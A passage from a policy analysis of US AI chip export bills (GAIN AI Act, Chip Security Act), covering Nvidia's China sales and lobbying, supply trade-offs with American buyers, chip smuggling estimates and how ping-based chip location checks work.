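- operating income of $44.3 billion.

Nvidia returned $41.1 billion to shareholders over the full fiscal year, about one and a half times its last quarter's operating expenses, annualized. It can therefore pay for more research whenever it thinks the research is worthwhile.

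Actual sales of the H20 were also tiny at the time, at about $50 million in the previous quarter, according to Shanthi M (2025), in *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*. That was less than 0.1% of Nvidia's $57 billion in revenue.

Nvidia was fighting for a much larger future business in China. It could have sold as much as $50 billion worth of AI chips there over the following year, according to *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*, a newspaper report from autumn 2025. Spread evenly over four quarters, that is $12.5 billion a quarter, equal to about 18% of the revenue Nvidia reported in the last quarter of its fiscal year.

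But GAIN would not have cost the company all of that revenue. When an American buyer uses the right of first refusal, the seller still sells the chips at the price it offered the Chinese buyer. It loses revenue if the sale to China is blocked and nobody else buys the chips, which could happen if an unfilled order for a different chip blocks the sale. It might also earn less per chip. Brookings argues that buyers would offer less for a deal they could lose at the last minute.

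The argument may be stronger for smaller chipmakers, which have less profit to draw on than Nvidia. AMD also had a license deal for China and would have needed the same certificate.

CSIS also says that export controls have led American companies to spend engineering time on weaker chips, which it calls "innovation in reverse". The H20 is an obvious example. GAIN would have removed much of the reason to build it, but would also have created new limits for engineers to design around, such as 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

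### Would China's customers go to Huawei?

The claim about Huawei is harder to settle. CSIS warned in early 2023 of "designing out", in which China and other countries respond to controls by developing products without American technology. The United States would then lose both the sales and the ability to control the products. Brookings argues that a chipmaker could avoid GAIN's disclosure rules by leaving China, but that this would give competitors an enormous market and help build a global AI industry on foreign technology.

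Supporters reply that China is trying to replace American chips anyway. Nvidia's experience in 2025 partly supports their argument. BIS approved H20 sales in August, yet few Chinese companies seem to have bought the chip. Mike Rounds, the South Dakota senator, said after meeting Huang in December that Nvidia was not selling chips in China. Congress had not passed GAIN, so the bill can't have driven those customers away.

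Huang, by contrast, said that China would not accept degraded chips, so Nvidia should offer "the most competitive chips we can". On this view, Chinese buyers turned down the H20 because it was too weak, and they might have kept buying from Nvidia if Washington had allowed it to sell something better.

Both explanations could be true. A Chinese cloud company may want H200s for the next two years while its government pushes it to switch to Huawei's chips as soon as Huawei can supply them. In that case, selling H200s would delay some of Huawei's sales but also give China's AI developers a lot of computing power in the meantime. The disagreement probably stems more from how people weigh these effects than from anything in GAIN's text.

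Neuffer also worried that customers outside China might decide American supply was unreliable if the United States could delay their shipments to serve its own buyers. This could happen even if the law applied only to a short list of countries, because Congress could lengthen the list later. But the administration created a similar risk itself when it reversed course on H20 sales in 2025.

### National security or protectionism

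Reason and CSIS both call GAIN protectionist. According to CSIS, export controls began as a way to keep the most advanced chips out of China, and GAIN would turn those controls into industrial policy by rationing less advanced chips in favor of American buyers. These include chips like the H20, which CSIS says pose no threat to national security.

The GAIN AI Act's security rationale is in tension with its priority for American buyers. An H20 that is dangerous in Chinese hands is still dangerous when no American wants to buy it, and if it isn't dangerous, the security case for stopping the sale is weak. Supporters can answer that the AI race is relative, so a chip that goes to an American company instead of a Chinese one helps the United States even if the chip has no military use. But that reasoning favors blocking the sale even when no American wants the chip. Banks and Warren moved roughly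 to that position in 2026, when they began reworking GAIN around a ban.

"Protectionism" is an odd word for GAIN, though. It usually means shielding domestic producers from foreign competition, often at their customers' expense. GAIN would do nearly the reverse by restricting American chipmakers to help the companies that buy from them. The closer precedent is the early postwar policy of limiting exports when goods were scarce at home.

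Reason also calls GAIN a "government-imposed price control". The bill would limit how sellers set prices by barring them from giving foreigners better terms than Americans, but it would not set or cap the prices themselves.

The AI chip controls of October 2022 can't have caused the decline that Reason cites in the American share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, because almost all of it came before them. The magazine is more convincing when it places GAIN among other interventions in the chip business in 2025, including the government's 15% cut of sales to China and its purchase of a 10% stake in Intel. Someone who thinks the government should stay out of such decisions has reason to oppose all three. The White House is in a weaker position to make that argument, since it arranged both deals.

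CSIS argues that export paperwork could slow deliveries to Americans as well as foreigners. This seems unlikely, because a domestic sale needs no export license. Brookings argues that electricity increasingly limits American AI more than chips do, so Congress should work on energy supply. Amazon and Microsoft both supported GAIN and donate to Brookings, so its funding doesn't explain its criticism of the bill.

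### Trade groups on the Chip Security Act

The White House directed its campaign at the GAIN AI Act. Trade groups led the opposition to the Chip Security Act, a bill on which Huizenga credited the administration with technical help.

In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, issued on March 3, 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association rejected "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms. Neuffer called the features "complex, costly, and unproven" and warned that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips. These objections about cost, timing and trust can be judged separately from the technical question of whether location checks work.

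#### Cost and lead time

Neither Neuffer's statement nor the Congressional Budget Office gave an estimate of what companies would spend. The cost depends on whether Commerce requires new hardware or accepts something cheaper, such as a firmware update or an annual inventory. Three weeks after Neuffer's statement, the House committee approved a substitute that accepts audits and allows more time, which addresses much of the complaint about "on-chip" mandates.

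Flynn's testimony is more about certainty than cost. Companies sign contracts and spend billions of dollars on custom chips long before delivery, so they want to know which rules will apply. Flynn argues that Congress should leave the details to BIS and not try to anticipate technology by fixing export control parameters in law for years. This is a better argument against GAIN, with its numerical thresholds, than against the Chip Security Act, which leaves most decisions to Commerce. But leaving decisions to Commerce also creates uncertainty, because a chipmaker can't know whether to prepare for pings or audits until Commerce writes its rule.

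Supporters have replied that the bill's scope "has always been" limited to data-center chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That isn't quite right, since the 2025 text also covered powerful gaming cards. Huizenga's June 2026 revision does fit that description.

#### Customers' trust

ITI's main concern is how foreign customers would see the law. Flynn accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but he argues that if the US government requires it, foreign customers may conclude that Washington controls the hardware they depend on. He says fears of an American "kill switch" have already driven a European Union proposal to assess reliance on foreign cloud services.

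Flynn had made a similar case in March 2026 in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, predicting that Chinese companies would advertise their own products as "tracking-free". He also objected to the bill's mention of "workload verification methods", which would check what kind of work a chip is doing. A government or bank might accept an American company knowing which building its chips are in, but it would have much stronger reasons to keep its computing tasks private. The bill only orders a study of such methods, and under the committee's substitute Commerce could decide not to require them. Still, dropping them from the study would remove one of the best reasons foreign customers have to worry.

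Flynn calls allies' concerns about American technology "unfounded". That doesn't defeat his argument, because mistaken fears can still drive customers away. But he names no customer who has threatened to leave over location checks. The European proposal concerns cloud services in general, and shows that distrust was already growing before Congress required any tracking.

Supporters expect the checks to have the opposite effect on sales. They argue that American companies could sell more advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia if there were less risk of the chips ending up in China, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). This is plausible for countries that Washington suspects are smuggling routes, where buyers may otherwise wait a long time for a license or not get one. A German buyer, who can already get chips easily,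 would gain little from the checks and might resent them. The trust argument is therefore strongest in countries where diversion is least likely. Huizenga's June revision would let Commerce set different mechanisms for different regions, which could reduce this problem.

ITI would rather Congress give BIS more money than require location checks. It supports a $215 million increase for fiscal year 2027, which Flynn says would raise the bureau's budget by 90%. More staff would help with investigations and speed up licensing, and Flynn says licensing delays make American suppliers look unreliable. But Congress could do both. The budget office estimates that the Chip Security Act would cost $12 million through 2031, much less than the increase ITI wants.

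Flynn also warns that foreign companies will take American sales if the United States acts without its allies. His main example is chipmaking equipment, where companies in allied countries sell tools to China that American rivals can't. The danger is probably smaller for AI chips, because no company in an allied country is a comparable alternative to Nvidia.

### How Nvidia lobbied in 2025

Nvidia fought hard against new limits in 2025, though it changed its position in late 2026. It spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly eight times the $640,000 it spent in 2024, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

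Banks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Nvidia was spending "literally millions" against GAIN, and has also put the figure at $5 million. Lobbying disclosures don't support the $5 million figure. Nvidia spent about that much on lobbying for all issues in 2025, and there was no GAIN amendment to oppose until September. The company spent $1.9 million in the third quarter, according to Legis1, and $1.46 million in the fourth, so even if all its lobbying from July to December had been about GAIN, the total would be $3.36 million.

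The real figure must be lower, because Nvidia was also lobbying on other issues. Its fourth-quarter filing, as reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, lists the Chip Security Act and the defense bill alongside quantum computing, energy, competition policy and workforce development. The filing does not divide the money among them, so outsiders can't tell how much went to GAIN.

Other companies also spent heavily on lobbying. Microsoft, which supported GAIN, spent $10.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about twice as much as Nvidia, though it lobbies on many issues. From July to September, Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending reached $1 million for the first time, and GAIN was one of the issues it lobbied on, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). AMD lobbied on the Chip Security Act in the same quarter.

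Nvidia also had influence through its trade association. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported in December 2026 that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, had helped direct the association's lobbying. CBS put the cost of the wider effort to protect sales to China at nearly $10.5 million, but that figure is uncertain because Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the source of $3.7 million of it in the filings. If CBS is right about Teter's role, lawmakers who heard the same objections from Nvidia and the association were not hearing from two independent sources.

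#### Meetings

Huang did much of the lobbying in person. On December 3, 2025, as negotiators were finishing the defense bill, he discussed export controls with Trump and then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. He also told reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office that he was in town to "answer questions about AI", according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

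Senators disagreed about whether to listen to Huang. Rounds called the committee meeting "a very healthy discussion". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped it because he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on chip sales to China. Warren, who was not invited, said Huang wanted to "lobby Republicans in secret" and should testify in public. Huang later declined to appear at the committee's hearing on June 11, 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*.

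#### Attacks on "doomers"

Nvidia also attacked the people behind GAIN. *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging* describes an "unconventional lobbying blitz" that portrayed the bill as the product of left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", a dismissive term for people who fear AI could destroy humanity. The article traces the label to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that sought to remake philanthropy by focusing on how many people benefit. Some of its followers decided to work on protecting humanity from AI. Nvidia's campaign drew Washington into a Silicon Valley dispute between doomers and "accelerationists", who want to develop AI faster.

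The attack had a factual basis, since AI safety groups did campaign for the bill, but it was a poor description of the senators who led the effort. Banks and Cotton are conservative Republicans whose public arguments were about China, and the article reports that Nvidia's campaign shocked Republicans who supported the measure. Banks responded on *War Room*, the right-wing podcast hosted by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, saying, "I don't know how anybody could be against this."

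## Did sales to China leave American buyers waiting?

The main factual argument for GAIN is that Americans wait longer for AI chips because chipmakers sell some to China. There is little sign of this in autumn 2025, when Congress was debating the bill, because Nvidia was selling almost no AI chips to China. In early 2026 Nvidia made new H200s for China. That probably meant American buyers got fewer of the better chips, though the loss was only a small share of what they had ordered.

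### What each side claimed

Banks and Warren opened SA 3714, as printed in the Congressional Record, with three claims about supply:

- Demand for advanced AI chips "far exceeds the supply", and Americans have to wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest ones.
- Chipmakers are selling to embargoed countries and countries close to them, so Americans can't get those chips.
- Production for those countries takes up capacity that would otherwise make chips for Americans.

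Nvidia denied all of this. A spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) that the company's sales abroad "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". In TipRanks' *Nvidia says rumors of sold out chips categorically false*, the company said it had enough H100s and H200s "to satisfy every order without delay" and that selling H20s had "no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products".

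Nvidia did not say that it could also deliver Blackwell chips without delay, and Blackwell was what most large buyers wanted by then.

### Were Americans waiting?

American buyers were probably waiting for Blackwell chips. The most detailed study of the question, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), cites a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwell chips in late 2025. In March 2026 Huang predicted at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, through 2027, and said "we are going to be short".

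A long order book does not prove that anyone got chips late, because customers order advanced chips well ahead. The technology analyst Paul Triolo has argued that waits of several months may be normal for them, according to Transformer. Huang's remark is better evidence, because a company that expects to be short of supply expects some customers to go without chips they want.

Combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, by IFP's count, and Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock. These figures support Nvidia's claim that anyone could buy an H200. They are also evidence against what Gregory Allen of CSIS told Transformer, that every Nvidia chip made since 2022 had many more willing buyers.

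Yet H200s were hard to rent. The median price of an hour on one rose from about $3.20 at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. Huang's comments about sold-out chips and Nvidia's claim of ample supply can both be true, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100 H200 GPUs are not sold out* treats them as a contradiction. A cloud company can rent out only the chips it has installed, and installing them takes buildings and electricity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company had been short of "the space or the power", not processors, and Amazon's Andy Jassy also named power as the likely bottleneck, as Brookings pointed out. A company in that position would rather use its limited electricity for Blackwells, which do more computing than H200s for the same power.

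More chips would not have helped the largest buyers much in late 2025. Small buyers may have been worse off, but there is little public evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Congress* (2025) says they are "at the back of the line" but supports this with reports about Nvidia's order book as a whole, not delivery times for startups or universities.

Nvidia's own figures don't answer the question either. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of its data center revenue and all other buyers for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to those other buyers had nearly tripled in a year, so Nvidia was clearly not serving only the largest cloud companies. But the other buyers include specialized AI cloud companies and industrial firms, which may be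 very large themselves.

### How much went to China

| Quarter ending | Sales to China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2.8 billion, all products billed to China | About 6% of total revenue |
| October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | About 0.1% of data center revenue |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips | About 2.2% of data center revenue |

The first figure comes from Fortune (2025) and covers more than AI chips. The October 2025 figure matters most for the debate over GAIN because the Senate passed its version that quarter. Sales of $50 million are too small to explain a backlog of millions of chips. VectorShift, which summarizes the earnings call, reports that large H20 orders never came because of geopolitics and Chinese competition.

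The sponsors had a better case for the months before April 2025, when the administration began to require a license for the H20. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* quotes an estimate that Nvidia had shipped more than a million H20s to China since late 2024. At the start of that period, customers had booked Blackwell production about a year ahead, so using capacity for H20s could have made American buyers wait longer.

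The H200 took longer to reach China than either government's announcements suggested. BIS made the sales possible in January 2026, but the first chips shipped only that summer (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in one quarter and was no longer shipping them.

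Kress did not explain why. Beijing had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. At a reported price of around $27,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 H200s. Adding the chips in Hong Kong gives roughly 690,000, close to the 700,000 that Nvidia had in stock before it made any more. Old stock could therefore have covered almost everything that left for China in 2026. But Nvidia also made about 250,000 new H200s early that year, and making those could have delayed American orders.

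### Which inputs the chips share

The scarce inputs are logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the logic dies for nearly all leading American AI chips and developed CoWoS, the packaging method those chips use. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

IFP distinguishes two ways that chips compete for these inputs. Two chips may use the same part, so a part used in one is unavailable for the other. Or they may use different parts made with much of the same equipment, in which case cutting production of one chip can increase the supply of the other only after a factory changes what it makes.

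| Input | H200 | Blackwell B200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic die | TSMC's 4N process | A close variant, made with the same core tools | A 3-nanometer process that shares 85–90% of the tools |
| Memory | HBM3e in stacks of eight layers | The same stacks | HBM4, a newer type that shares some production steps |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L, which shares some equipment | CoWoS-L |

A Chinese order can affect American buyers fastest through memory, because Nvidia can put a memory stack intended for an H200 on a B200 without any change by its suppliers. The two chips use different types of packaging, so TSMC would have to convert production lines to switch between them, which takes time. A brief run of H200s might therefore have little effect on Blackwell packaging, while a long one could delay the conversion. Amkor reportedly handles most of the packaging of H200s for China, which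 reduces TSMC's share of the work.

If Nvidia bought extra memory and factory time for the H200, instead of using what it had already reserved, other chip designers might get less, and their customers could end up waiting rather than Nvidia's. Google's latest AI chip is especially at risk of a shortage because it uses the same memory stacks and the same type of packaging as the H200.

This matters only if the inputs are scarce, as they were in early 2026. TSMC's chief executive had said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometer wafers was three times what it could supply. All three memory makers had sold their high-bandwidth memory for the whole of 2026, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. Nvidia has since spent heavily to secure supply. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports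 that Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and that Kress said its agreements ran to the end of the decade. These deals will help Nvidia's customers but may leave less supply for companies that buy from its rivals.

These inputs can't be recovered from a finished chip, so selling China an H200 that is already in a warehouse doesn't slow Blackwell production. It can only hurt an American buyer who wanted that same H200. The most charitable reading of Nvidia's claim about the H20 is probably that it referred to finished chips. When H20 sales reopened in July 2025, the company reportedly told Chinese customers that supply would be limited at first, which suggests it was selling existing stock. The claim is hard to believe if it applies to newly made chips in general.

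Nvidia's conduct in March 2026 is the best evidence that the H200 competes with better chips for production capacity. While waiting for Beijing to approve imports, the company reportedly stopped making H200s and used the capacity for Vera Rubin chips. It restarted H200 production later that month, after Huang said the approvals had come through.

### What 250,000 chips cost American buyers

An H200 has six stacks of memory and a B200 has eight. If Nvidia had not made the 250,000 new H200s and had put all their memory on B200s:

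- 250,000 × 6 = 1,500,000 stacks of memory
- 1,500,000 ÷ 8 = 187,500 B200s
- 187,500 ÷ 3,600,000 = about 5.2% of the Blackwell backlog

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power. If American buyers had the same share of both the backlog and the extra chips, they would have received about 141,000 more B200s, which is again 5.2% of the 2.7 million they had ordered. All 187,500 would have been 6.9% of their orders. If Nvidia needed a year to work through the backlog, the H200s delayed it by a little under three weeks.

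The same method gives a range for other volumes. The second row below uses IFP's upper estimate of what BIS's January rule would allow, and the third uses reported Chinese orders. Both assume Nvidia would sell its 700,000 old chips first.

| H200s for China | Newly made | B200s the memory could supply | Share of Blackwell backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production in early 2026 | 250,000 | 187,500 | 5.2% |
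| 1 million, roughly the most the rule would allow | 300,000 | 225,000 | 6.3% |
| 2 million, as Chinese companies reportedly ordered | 1,300,000 | 975,000 | 27% |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that memory makers could not have produced any more and that Nvidia had enough logic dies and packaging for the extra B200s. If either was scarcer than memory, Nvidia would have made fewer B200s. IFP, which has argued for tighter controls, says its trade-off figures are maximums. TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, makes the same basic point in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), writing that extra Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers" when supply is tight.

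So Banks and Warren were right that production for China can take capacity from Americans, but American companies would have waited almost as long if China had bought no chips, because they want far more than anyone can make. The last row shows that without a limit on volume, Chinese demand was large enough to lengthen the wait considerably.

Other buyers also lose more computing power than the delay suggests. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, so 187,500 B200s equal about 426,000 H200s, or roughly a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. IFP estimates that for each new H200 for China, other buyers lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. Someone worried about the AI race could reasonably care about that loss even if the delay is short.

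### Would small buyers get the chips?

On paper, SA 3714 would help small buyers by letting them ask for part of an order or combine their requests. A university lab that wanted 64 of the H200s would pay about $1.7 million at $27,000 each, before the cost of servers, networking and electricity. H200s sold online for $30,000 to $34,000 each, so the lab would save between $190,000 and $450,000.

Large cloud companies would be less interested in that offer. Some customers reportedly paid as little as $17,000 to $19,000 for an H200, and the biggest buyers tend to get the best discounts. The right of first refusal on old H200s could therefore help the small firms and universities that the sponsors named. But Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of these chips left over, which suggests that few American buyers wanted them even at prices not far above China's.

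A newer chip would attract the large companies too. If Nvidia offered China a Blackwell chip such as the proposed B30A, cloud companies with unfilled Blackwell orders could request the whole shipment, and Nvidia could choose them over a university. The later bills' 15-business-day deadline for moving ahead with a purchase would also favor cloud companies, because a startup may first have to raise money and a university may need approval from several offices.

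Many startups would not use the right because they rent their computing power. They would benefit only if a cloud company bought the chips, had the electricity to run them, and rented them out. That could help, since more supply should hold down rental prices. Startups would gain little if the cloud company used the chips for its own AI models or leased them all to a large developer.

### Could buyers block exports on purpose?

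A bluff would cost nothing under SA 3714. Under the later bills, a rival of Alibaba or DeepSeek that wanted to use the right of first refusal to stop a sale of 10,000 H200s would have to be ready to spend about $270 million, though it would get the chips.

The rule on backlogs could block a sale more easily, since one overdue order is enough. With millions of Blackwells on order, Nvidia would probably have had some late deliveries at almost any time in 2026. If BIS counted Blackwells as comparable to H200s, Nvidia could not have sold China even the H200s it already had in stock, although selling them delayed nobody's Blackwells.

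The later bills' definition of a backlog depends on standard lead times, so it could also miss a severe shortage. If every customer waits a year, a year may become the standard, and no one would count as backlogged. For the test to measure what the sponsors care about, BIS would have to set a fixed normal delivery time, perhaps based on a period when supply was ample.

Another weakness is that a seller has to sign the certificate when it applies for an export license, and it may already have made the chips by then. Refusing the license would not recover the memory used in them. It would only discourage the seller from building for China next time, as long as the seller expected BIS to be strict.

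BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 has the same problem. It requires applicants to certify that exports will not delay American orders and that production for China will not take foundry capacity from chips for American users, but it gives no method for checking either claim. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies anyway. The approvals may have been sound if the chips came from old stock, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

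### What a notice portal could show

Records from the portal in SA 3714 would test the sponsors' claim that sales to China keep chips from American buyers. If Nvidia posted 100,000 old H200s at $27,000 each and Americans bought most of them, the sponsors would be right about those chips. If Americans bought only a few hundred, Nvidia would be right about old stock. The chips in Hong Kong would make a good first trial if BIS counted completed purchases and not just requests.

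A portal that recorded only offers and requests would reveal little about production capacity. To measure that, BIS would also need:

- the date on which Nvidia made each batch of chips for China, to separate old stock from new production;
- the order date, promised delivery date and actual delivery date for comparable American orders, by chip and by type of buyer;
- the prices that buyers of different sizes paid; and
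- information from TSMC and the memory makers about which other orders could have used the same capacity.

With these records, BIS could check whether American deliveries slipped after Nvidia started making H200s for China and recovered after it paused production in March 2026. If B200 and Vera Rubin deliveries sped up in the following months by more than factory expansion would explain, that would support the sponsors' argument. Records by type of buyer would show whether startups and universities gained from the extra supply or the largest cloud companies took it all.

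Much of this information is commercially sensitive, and Nvidia could reasonably object to publishing it order by order. BIS could instead publish quarterly summary figures, such as the median delay for universities or the share of chips offered to China that Americans bought.

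## Could location checks catch smuggled chips?

Location checks could probably expose the kind of smuggling alleged in the biggest known cases, in which a company orders chips for a data center in Southeast Asia and sends them on to China. They would find few of the chips already in China and would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Engineers have built prototypes and Nvidia now has its own version, but there is little public evidence of how well the checks work against people trying to fool them.

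### How many chips have reached China?

In May 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On December 3, 2026, testifying as Nvidia's chief executive, he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He did not tell senators how many chips had been smuggled, so outsiders have to estimate the number. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls that number the most important thing the hearings could have established.

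*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. This often-cited figure is the median from a model run many times with different assumptions, and the results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. The model covers two smuggling routes. On one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers outside China and ship them in. On the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large lots from server makers or chipmakers, and send part of each order to China. The report bases the number of fronts and the size of orders on public reporting where possible.

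CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that this data is patchy and probably unreliable.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, extends the estimate through 2025 by combining two methods. On the export side, Epoch listed public allegations covering about 157,000 chips, then adjusted the total down for claims that may be false and up for smuggling that nobody noticed. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by how much each might sell. It reports the combined result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

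| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | About 103,000, by Epoch's conversion |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch's median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and about 3% of the world's.

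These estimates share many assumptions, which may partly explain why they look consistent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about Chinese sellers. The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch's median guess is 25%, within a range of 10% to 80%. If the share is 10%, the known cases imply eight times as much total smuggling as they would at 80%.

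The known cases are also in dispute. Chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation, make up about two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). If so, Epoch's total is much too high. But Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, cites a report that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, which would be more than all the chips on Epoch's list.

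Trade records provide evidence that doesn't rely on informants or guesses about sellers. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per chip that Epoch assumes for the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would cover roughly 100,000 chips. Customs figures from two countries can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third country, so the gap supports the other estimates but doesn't prove them.

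### The Super Micro case

On March 19, 2026, federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. A third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, remained a fugitive, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate export control law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Super Micro is not a defendant.

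According to the indictment, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say the defendants and a network of brokers sent most of them to China, including about $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, as Converge Digest reported. Epoch estimates the whole order at about 80,000 chips. If only half reached China, this case would account for 40,000 smuggled chips.

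The buyer's size should have raised suspicion. Grunewald identifies it from press reports as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and calculates that its servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of that capacity.

The dummy servers were allegedly kept in the buyer's warehouses to convince Super Micro's own compliance staff that the real ones were still there, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The conspirators also allegedly prepared for a Commerce Department visit in December 2025. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

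Replicas like these would not pass an electronic location check, because they have no working chip to respond to it. If the buyer had needed to bring every server online in Thailand within, say, 60 days of delivery, Super Micro could have learned in the summer of 2025 that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth had never come online there. Without such a deadline, the buyer could have said that the servers were in storage awaiting installation.

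### How a ping-based check works

The check relies on two facts. An advanced AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key that identifies it, and no signal can travel faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) both describe the method, which works roughly like this:

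1. The chipmaker gives each chip a unique key and keeps a record of which key belongs to which chip.
2. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the signature back.
4. The server checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
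5. The server measures how long the exchange took and works out how far away the chip could be.

The calculation in the last step is simple:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in ordinary optical fiber, compared with about 300 km per ms for light in a vacuum. A cautious inspector would use the higher speed, because radio links and some newer kinds of fiber are faster than ordinary fiber.

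| Round-trip time | Maximum distance in fiber | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip after 5 ms. The chip is then within about 500 km if the signal traveled over fiber, and at most 750 km away even if it traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, couldn't have replied that fast, because the round trip would take at least 26 ms over fiber and 17 ms in a vacuum.

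A slow reply gives much less information about where the chip is. Cables rarely run in a straight line, networks get congested, and the chip needs some time to sign. A chip in Singapore could take 40 ms to reply when the network is congested. Because these delays only add time, the server can send many challenges and use the fastest reply. If several landmark servers do this, each one's fastest reply limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

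#### Choosing the time limit

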